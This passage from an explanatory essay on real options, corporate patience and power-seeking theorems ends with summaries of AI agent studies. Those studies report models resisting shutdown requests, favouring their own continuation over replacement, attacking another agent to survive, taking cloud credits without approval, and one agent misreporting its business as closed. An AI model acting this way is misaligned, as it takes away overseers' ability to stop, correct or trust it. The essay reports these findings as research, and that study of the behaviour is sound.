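However, a high hurdle rate can reflect the value of waiting as well as impatience. The CFOs in Graham's surveys gave other reasons, such as a shortage of money or management time and a wish to allow for forecasting mistakes. Only one company in five said it accepted every project that passed the hurdle. So the hurdle rate probably combines impatience, option value and caution, and we can't tell from the number alone how much each contributes.

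### Plans that are reliable for two years

Managers may also neglect the distant future because they can't predict it. In 2018, US CFOs told Graham's team that their plans were reliable for only about two years, and recalled that five years earlier they had been reliable for about three. Over the same period, the expected life of their new projects fell by one or two years. These comparisons rely on the CFOs' memory, but they suggest that firms chose shorter projects partly because they trusted their forecasts less.

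This problem differs from impatience because a firm could care as much about 2036 as about next year and still not know which investments will be useful by then. The agents in the theorems don't have this difficulty.

CFOs also tend to underestimate how wrong their forecasts could be. In early 2019, Graham asked them for a revenue figure that they had only a 10% chance of falling below. In the United States, 28% fell below it, even though the economy grew about as fast that year as economists had expected. An investment banker told Graham about energy companies whose worst case was an oil price of $80 a barrel when the price was $100. The banker spent weeks persuading them to consider $70, and the price soon fell far below that.

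A firm that underestimates uncertainty will underestimate the value of waiting. If the true volatility is 30% but the managers believe it is 20%, they will invest in the $100 million project when it is worth $200 million, although they should wait until it is worth about $280 million. Graham suggests that a high hurdle rate may be partly a correction for this. Managers who have had unpleasant surprises may demand a bigger margin without fixing their forecasts. The two errors could then roughly cancel, and the firm would invest at about the right time.

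Investor pressure can also shorten horizons. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) found that executives were willing to give up long-run value for smooth earnings. Suppose a firm cancels maintenance worth $3 million over the next few years to avoid reporting a $1 million drop in profit this quarter. The owners lose, but the executives avoid an awkward conversation with investors and perhaps a threat to their jobs. This matters both for how patient firms are and for whether a firm is a single decision-maker, because executives may have a shorter horizon than the owners they work for.

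### Companies that may not last

Patience also depends on whether the firm will survive long enough to use its options. *The Mortality of Companies* by Daepp and colleagues (2015) examines the life expectancy of listed companies. If a company has a 5% chance each year of closing and leaving its owners with nothing, its chance of surviving ten years is about 60%. At a cost of capital of 8.4%, the owners should value $1 million in ten years at about $267,000, compared with $446,000 if survival were certain.

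But this calculation would be too pessimistic for a company that disappears because another firm buys it. Its shareholders get paid, and the buyer can still use its leases and patents. For an agent in the theorems, shutdown is permanent, and nobody else takes over its goal. A takeover is more like a transfer of control, and it may be the most profitable option the company ever had for its shareholders, though managers who lose their jobs will probably view it less favorably.

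Graham points out that of the 20 most valuable US companies in 2000, only Walmart, Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson were still in the top 20 in 2020. Being large and well funded didn't keep the other 17 there. But this is weak evidence about whether they kept their options open, since a company can hold many options and still be overtaken by one with better luck.

### The price of keeping control

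How much firms adjust their hurdle rates for overhead gives a rough idea of what it costs to run another project. Hurdle rates were 4 to 5 percentage points lower at firms that counted all their overhead than at other firms. On a $10 million project, that difference is $400,000 to $500,000 a year for planning, administration and marketing. Not all of this is the cost of keeping an option open, because a firm with no choices left would still have to do its accounts. But the difference shows that firms expect to pay for upkeep that the simplest models leave out.

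A new business can distract managers from the old one, a cost that accounts rarely show. Rawley (2010) examined coordination costs in taxi fleets that added limousines, in *Diversification, Coordination Costs, and Organizational Rigidity*. Taxis suit such a study because they continue to do the same simple job after the limousines arrive, so a researcher can check whether they do it less well.

Suppose a fleet has 100 taxis that each contribute $20,000 a year, and its limousines will bring in another $150,000. If the taxis' contribution falls by 5% because the same managers now have to run both services, the fleet loses $100,000 on taxis but gains $50,000 overall. If it falls by 10%, the fleet is $50,000 worse off. The owner could still sell the limousines, but someone who looked only at the limousines' accounts would see a profitable business and keep it. Such costs are relevant to the assumption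 that options are free to maintain. They also help explain why investors such as Elliott call for diversified companies to split.

### Rules for people who don't all agree

A large firm also has to get hundreds of managers to act on the same plan. One executive told Graham that her company treated its hurdle rate as "sacred". The rate never changed, so mid-level employees knew what head office would accept. Changing it often would have made decisions less consistent.

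Most firms seem to behave similarly. According to Gormsen and Huber, they change their hurdle rates less than once in five years, but most revise their estimates of the cost of capital every year. So the finance department usually knows that the cost of capital has changed, but the firm keeps using the old hurdle rate. In the United States, the average gap between the hurdle rate and the estimated cost of capital grew by about 2.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2021. When a firm's gap grew by one point, its investment rate fell by 0.8 points over the following year.

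A single decision-maker that carried out its own plan would have no obvious reason to ignore new information in this way. It may be sensible for an organization, because a fixed rule is easier to explain and harder to manipulate. Many executives told investors that stable rates stop managers from building empires. The drawback is that the firm responds more slowly. This seems to matter most to firms with strong competitors, which have not let the gap grow as much as firms with more power over their markets have.

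Secrecy about the cost of capital makes it harder for employees to follow the same plan. In an October 2025 survey of 295 practitioners by AFP, an association of finance professionals, 78% of organizations shared their cost of capital only with people who needed to know it. About half adjusted their hurdle rates for risks such as volatility, geopolitics and regulation, which is loosely consistent with option theory.

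Internal politics also affects who gets the money. In an earlier survey that Graham cites, 70% of US firms said the reputation of the manager asking for money influenced how they divided funds, and nearly half said gut feeling affected investment. Some firms calculate a project's value mainly to justify a decision they have already made.

### Merck and the choice of inputs

An option calculation can be especially easy to distort in this way. *Real Options Analysis and Strategic Decision Making* (Bowman and Moskowitz, 2001) examined the American drug company Merck's valuation of a research investment as an option. Driouchi and Bennett cite the paper when discussing a common difficulty, that managers can't always find suitable figures for the formula.

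The Black-Scholes formula, the standard one for share options, uses five numbers: the asset's value today, the price the option holder would pay for it, the time left, the volatility and the interest rate. For a share option, all but the volatility are public, and traders can estimate that from past prices. Nobody trades a drug in development, and there may be no contract that sets a deadline, so a manager has to choose substitutes for the missing numbers, such as the volatility of small biotechnology companies' shares.

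The figures in this example are hypothetical, not Merck's. Suppose a research programme would give a company the right to launch a drug at a cost of $100 million. The finished drug would be worth $80 million today, and the interest rate is 4%. The formula then gives the value of the right as follows.

| Volatility | Decision in two years | Decision in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $9 million | $17 million |
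| 60% | $23 million | $35 million |

If the research costs $15 million, the company should reject it under the first combination and accept it under the other three. A scientist who wants the programme to continue could defend any of these figures.

The table also assumes that the company loses nothing by waiting. If a patent is running out and the drug loses 8% of its value each year, the right to decide in four years at 30% volatility is worth $6.5 million instead of $17 million. The two extra years then add about $2 million to its value, compared with $8 million in the table.

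The method can still be useful, because a company can try several sets of inputs and see whether the answer changes, as in the table. But a good valuation depends on people reporting what they believe, and some may gain by exaggerating, a problem that an agent in the theorems doesn't face. In *Reality Check for Real Options*, the economist Nalin Kulatilaka warns that "you can make any project look good if you build in enough options".

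### Projects that nobody stops

An option formula also assumes that a company will drop a project that turns out badly. *Reality Check for Real Options* points out that the formula overstates the option's value if the company lacks the discipline to stop.

Suppose a project costs $10 million now and another $30 million next year. By then the firm will know whether the project is worth $60 million or $10 million, which are equally likely. A firm that always drops the project when it is worth only $10 million gains $30 million half the time, or $15 million on average, so the project is worth $5 million after the initial payment. A firm that never drops it loses another $20 million in the bad case, so the same project is worth minus $5 million. To break even, the firm has to drop at least half of its bad projects.

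Adner and Levinthal predicted that firms would find this difficult, and researchers have since looked for the problem in different industries. *Throwing Good Money after Bad?* (Guler, 2007) studies venture capitalists who keep funding weak companies. Venture capital is an important case because investors normally pay in stages, and each payment is an opportunity to stop. If even these investors find it hard to stop, dividing an investment into stages isn't enough to ensure that they stop funding weak companies.

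*Time to Exit* (Elfenbein and Knott, 2015) studies banks and distinguishes rational, behavioural and organizational reasons for delaying exit. Staying open at a loss can be the right choice, as with the gold mines, but a bank may also stay open because its managers are too optimistic or because they would lose their jobs if it closed. Only the last reason is directly about whether the firm is a single decision-maker, because a lone owner could also be too optimistic.

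Under a power-seeking theorem, a bank that stays open keeps more options, whatever its reason for staying open. But if the people who run it can't bring themselves to close it, the bank has in practice lost the option to close. Its owners may also be losing money they could have used elsewhere. So a firm that holds on to everything doesn't necessarily behave more like an optimal agent than one that gives things up.

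### Deciding in advance when to stop

Defenders of real options reply that firms can design their projects to avoid these weaknesses. Alexander van Putten and Ian MacMillan argued in 2004 that a company without the discipline to abandon failing projects is gambling rather than investing. *Making Real Options Valuation a Real Option* (2023) quotes them approvingly. They think much of the value comes from being able to "ruthlessly abandon floundering projects" before the big payments are due. The usual tools are staged funding and stopping conditions that managers set before they become attached to the project.

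In the example above, a firm that stops 40% of its bad projects loses $1 million on average. Suppose instead that a committee that had no part in starting the project decides on the second payment, and that it stops 80% of the bad projects. The average project is then worth $3 million. But strict committees also stop some good projects. If this one stops a fifth of them, the average value falls by $3 million, to zero. That is still better than losing $1 million, but the firm would do better with slightly looser rules if they saved enough good projects.

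Hurdle rates are the best-documented rules of this kind, although they govern how projects start rather than how they end. They appear to affect firms' behavior. Gormsen and Huber found 211 cases in which a firm mentioned both its hurdle rate and the return on an actual project. Firms with hurdle rates one percentage point higher had project returns about 1.26 points higher on average.

But higher returns don't prove that the rule made the owners richer. Suppose a firm's capital costs 8.4% a year and it can invest $10 million in each of two projects, one returning 20% a year and the other 11%. With a hurdle rate of 15%, it takes only the first and reports an average return of 20%. If it took both, the average would fall to 15.5%, but the owners would gain another $260,000 a year after paying for the capital. Executives may also prefer to tell investors about projects that did well.

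Some companies seem to have made option reasoning part of how they work. Of the 23 Scandinavian firms that used real options, 21 also calculated net present value. One CFO described valuing a project first as if nothing could change, then adding the value of the options. Another thought real options had probably become the company's leading method without anyone noticing. These firms at least put a separate figure on flexibility, so someone could later check whether they used that flexibility. The check would require records of both abandoned and finished projects, and of the conditions for stopping that the firms set at the start.

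## Experiments with people, simulated firms and AI agents

In a laboratory, researchers set the price and lifetime of an option and often know which strategy earns the most. They can change the cost or the time horizon and see how players respond, which they can't do with a real option such as an oil lease. But the stakes are usually a few dollars, and players choose from a short list of actions that someone else chose for them.

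### Paying to keep doors open

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had 157 people play a computer game with three rooms. Each player had 100 clicks. A click inside any room paid 3 cents on average, and a click on a door moved the player to another room but paid nothing. For some players, the doors stayed open throughout. For the others, a door shrank with every click they spent elsewhere. Clicking on the door restored it, but after 15 clicks elsewhere it disappeared for good.

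Players switched rooms 7.5 times on average when the doors were permanent and 16.7 times when the doors could vanish. The most profitable strategy was to pick one room and stay there. Players earned 8% less than they would have with that strategy when the doors were permanent, and 14% less when the doors could vanish.

Some of this switching made sense, because the players didn't know that all the rooms paid the same. Suppose a player is earning 3 cents a click and could try a room that is equally likely to average 2.5 or 3.5 cents. Switching rooms uses up one click, and learning which kind of room it is takes five more. Trying the room gains the player 9 cents on average with 60 clicks left, because there is plenty of time to benefit from a better room, but loses a cent on average with 20 left.

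In a second experiment, Shin and Ariely told some players that the three rooms had the same average. A player who only wants money then has no reason to switch, but the threat of losing a door still increased switching, and the information didn't clearly weaken this effect. Across the experiment, players with vanishing doors gave up on their first room after about 27 of their 50 clicks, compared with 10 for players with permanent doors. In a third experiment, some players paid 3 cents per switch and switched somewhat less, but vanishing doors still greatly increased switching.

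In one version, players could bring back a vanished door for free, so they could not lose an option for good. They still switched doors 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 when doors never vanished. Shin and Ariely conclude that people mainly disliked seeing a door disappear and cared less about having the choice later.

Keeping an option is rational if the chance that it will improve a later decision is worth more than the upkeep. These players often kept doors open, despite the upkeep, when there was no such chance. No theorem about optimal behaviour predicts that, and in an option model a door that can't lead to better pay has no value. Ranking the players by how many doors they kept open would have put some of the worst players at the top.

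Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, suggest that the habit of keeping options open comes from settings where it works. They had 63 students play slot machines in three virtual casinos. They told the students that the machines got worse with use in one casino, improved with use in another and stayed the same in the third, although the real payoffs followed the same pattern in all three. In the stable casino, the threat of losing a room raised the number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9, much as in the original game. The threat had its largest effect where students expected their current machine to get worse, which is when an alternative would be most useful. A firm whose main product is ageing has a similar reason to maintain a second one.

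The extra switching didn't help the students find the best machine, though, and in the other two casinos they had almost stopped switching by the second or third quarter of the game. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, gave players nine options and found them more willing to abandon poor ones when the differences were easier to see.

### Investing too soon

People tend to make the opposite mistake when the option is a right to invest. Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, showed subjects an investment whose value, V, moved randomly with an upward trend. A subject could pay a fixed cost, C, at any moment to receive V, but the opportunity could also expire at any moment without warning. The best plan is to invest when V first reaches:

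V\* = (1 + w\*) × C

Here w\* is the premium for waiting, which depends on the trend, the volatility and the risk that the opportunity expires. In the earlier example of a $100 million project, w\* was 1.

According to the working-paper version, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, 69 subjects each played 80 rounds. When w\* was low, they invested close to the best point on average. When it was medium or high, they invested too early, though they waited longer in the games where they should have. By the last 20 rounds, they were approaching the best point in these games too.

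The subjects seem to have learned from two kinds of regret. Suppose investing costs $10 and the best plan is to invest when the value reaches $15. A subject who invests at $12 and watches the value climb to $20 has a reason to wait longer next time, while one who holds out for $15 and sees the opportunity expire at $14 has a reason to invest sooner. Oprea and colleagues found that subjects reacted reliably to losses from investing too early, and that their reactions to losses from waiting too long were stronger on average but much less uniform. In simulations, players who learned this way ended up close to the best plan.

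A company that builds one steel plant a decade gets no such practice. The result therefore shows that people can learn to wait, but not that managers do. The subjects also responded too little to differences in volatility, whereas the Texas oil companies that Kellogg studied changed their drilling by about the right amount. The oil companies had far more money at stake and could look up the market's forecast of volatility.

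In a related laboratory test, Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013) found that subjects waited longer when risk was higher, as option theory predicts. They also waited longer when they knew less about the odds, which doesn't fit the experiment's model if people dislike unknown odds. In the doctoral thesis *Flexibility in investment decisions under uncertainty*, Collins found that respondents tended to put a lower value on investments with more time before they expired. This is a clearer mistake because, other things equal, a four-year right lets its owner do everything that a two-year right does, so it can't be worth less.

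So people give up too much to keep an option that is visibly disappearing, and often invest too early when they could wait. One possible reason is that a disappearing option looks like a loss, while someone who invests early gets something in return and may not notice that they gave up the chance to wait. This is a guess based on two rather different games, but it would help to explain how the same firm could drill its wells too soon and keep a hopeless research project going for years.

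### Simulated firms with imperfect information

In the investment game, the screen always showed the project's true value. Managers usually have to rely on evidence that can be wrong, such as a test market or a laboratory result. The working paper *Real Real Options* (Posen, Leiblein and Chen, 2014) comb的ines a standard option model with a bandit model, in which a player learns what each slot machine pays only by playing it, as in the door game. The standard option formula is a special case of the combined model in which managers have precise information and act on it correctly.

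The project described earlier shows how much depends on that assumption. It costs $10 million now and $30 million next year, and is equally likely to be worth $60 million or $10 million. The firm can stop before the second payment. The table shows the project's average value with different kinds of information, ignoring interest.

| What the firm has to go on before the second payment | Value of the right to continue | Value of the whole project |
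|---|---|---|
| The truth | $15 million | $5 million |
| One test that is right 80% of the time | $10 million | $0 |
| Two such tests, combined correctly | $10.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Two such tests, but the manager stops after any bad result | $9.2 million | −$0.8 million |
| One test that is right 60% of the time | $5 million | −$5 million |

A test that is right only 60% of the time doesn't help here, because the firm would do equally well by always continuing. In the fourth row, the manager misreads good data by stopping after any bad result. One good result and one bad one put the chances back to even, and an even chance of gaining $30 million or losing $20 million is still worth taking. The manager therefore abandons so many good projects that the second test leaves the firm worse off.

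The rule that uncertainty makes options more valuable also assumes that the firm will learn the truth in time. If it did, and this project could be worth either $70 million or nothing, the value of the right to continue would rise from $15 million to $20 million. But a more uncertain project may also be harder to judge. If the accuracy of a single test fell from 80% to 60% as the project became more uncertain, the value of the right would fall from $10 million to $6 million.

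Posen and colleagues argue that the standard formula gives a value far higher than firms can obtain, so managers who follow it strictly risk expensive mistakes. They think this could explain why managers tend to pass up flexibility when uncertainty is high. If they are right, the low figures in the surveys partly reflect good judgement. But a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions about how managers learn, not that managers learn that way or that this is why they avoid the formula.

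### What AI agents say and do

The theorem for trained agents assumes that training leaves some of an agent's goals to chance, and researchers can now observe what trained systems do. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark has 76 written scenarios on subjects such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and deception, and another model judges each answer.

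These scenarios mostly measure what a model will write. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scenarios and counts an answer against the model if it proposes or endorses such a strategy. Some prompts also come close to requesting one. In a scenario about a climate conference, the model is asked to include "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice".

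In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran the benchmark on OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published versions from many stages of training. Instrumental behaviour appeared in 25% of answers after the model had learned to imitate sample answers, and in 38% after it had trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The share peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end. In a larger version of the model, it fell from 36% before reinforcement learning to 22% after.

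The fall is more reliable than the peak, because two judging models agreed on 88% of the final answers but only 55% of those at the peak. The fall is evidence against the view that more reinforcement learning always brings more power-seeking. But this training rewarded answers that a computer could check, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown rarely helps. Training a model to run a business might have a different effect.

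In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) scored what models did rather than what they said. Ten models worked on seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules. In one task, a team is about to run out of credits for its cloud service, and the agent can take credits from another team without approval.

The agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. The rate rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210 when the official procedure couldn't succeed. For example, when the team was 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference.

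When the shortcut was allowed, agents used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it no longer helped with the task. This is the most useful comparison for the theorems, and it suggests that usefulness itself matters. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the agents were planning against their users, and caution that the results don't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. The agents were only trying to finish a handful of assigned tasks. A closer test of the theorems would keep the environment fixed, shuffle the goals among its outcomes and count how often the agent kept its options open.

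### Requests to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of unfinished programming work and recorded how seven models responded in a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from their operator.

On average, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set. The rates for GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

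An agent that cared only about finishing its task would almost always ignore such a request, because it can't finish after it stops. These low rates suggest that training has given the models other aims, such as following instructions. Thorstad says an argument for AI takeover has to rule out this kind of restraint.

Without the signature check, Fable 5's rate on the second set rose from zero to 23%, and Qwen's reached 47.5%. Some of this may be sensible caution about forged requests. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none. But caution doesn't explain everything, because 61% of the failures to comply in the developers' sessions came after the check had confirmed the request was genuine. The most common explanation the models gave in those sessions was that the task came first,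 though a model's explanation may not be the real cause.

An agent that persuaded its operator not to send a request would pass this test. The test also covers only goals given in the prompt, so it can't show how a model would pursue a goal it had picked up in training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the case for catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs substantially more evidence than experiments had provided, and the low rates in the later *ShutdownMod* tests don't provide that evidence.

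### Keeping the old system

Records rarely show whether a firm keeps an old machine because switching is costly or because its managers are protecting their jobs. Researchers who use a language model can reverse the roles in the scenario and ask the model again.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to choose between a working AI system and a replacement with slightly higher test scores. Each model answered once as the existing system and once as the replacement, with the same scores both times. Thirteen models favoured whichever system they were playing in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5%. Models playing the existing system often cited switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned, then dismissed those costs when they played the replacement.

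This shows that the arguments about cost were often excuses, but not necessarily that the models were trying to survive. A model told to play one side may argue for it as a lawyer would.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, did not assign agents to sides. They put the agents in a simulated world where each step used energy and an agent died when it ran out. The agents gathered energy without being told to stay alive. Once they had plenty, those running on GPT-4.1-mini settled down, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring.

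When two agents had almost no energy and no way to find more, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. In another test, GPT-4o always obeyed an instruction to fetch treasure by a safe route but obeyed only a third of the time when the route was deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably very few trials, and the models are now old. GPT-4o's attacks are also weak evidence of a fixed drive to survive, because a change of wording mostly removed them.

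### Agents in charge of a business

Business simulations bring AI agents closest to the decisions of a firm. In Shi, Li and colleagues' *AutoVend* (2026), an agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan and a choice of 1,372 products. Stock in the shared warehouse gives the agent options, since it can send the stock to whichever machine needs it. But each item costs 0.03 yuan a day to store and expires after 30 or 90 days. Storing 10,000 items for a month would cost 9,000 yuan, almost a quarter of the starting cash.

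Four of the five models ended up with less than a simple rule-based program. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to poor management of stock commitments and to storage and delivery costs that wiped out other gains. The simulation doesn't test whether agents build up reserves unprompted, because they are told to finish with as much cash and unexpired stock as possible. Unexpired stock counts at its full cost on the last day, so a full warehouse at the end may just reflect the scoring.

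In one run of *Vending-Bench* (2025), an earlier simulation with a single vending machine, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried and failed to use an abandonment option. It couldn't stock its machine, so it sent emails announcing that the business was closing. The simulation had no way to close the business, so the fees continued. The agent treated the business as already closed and complained that the fees were unauthorized.
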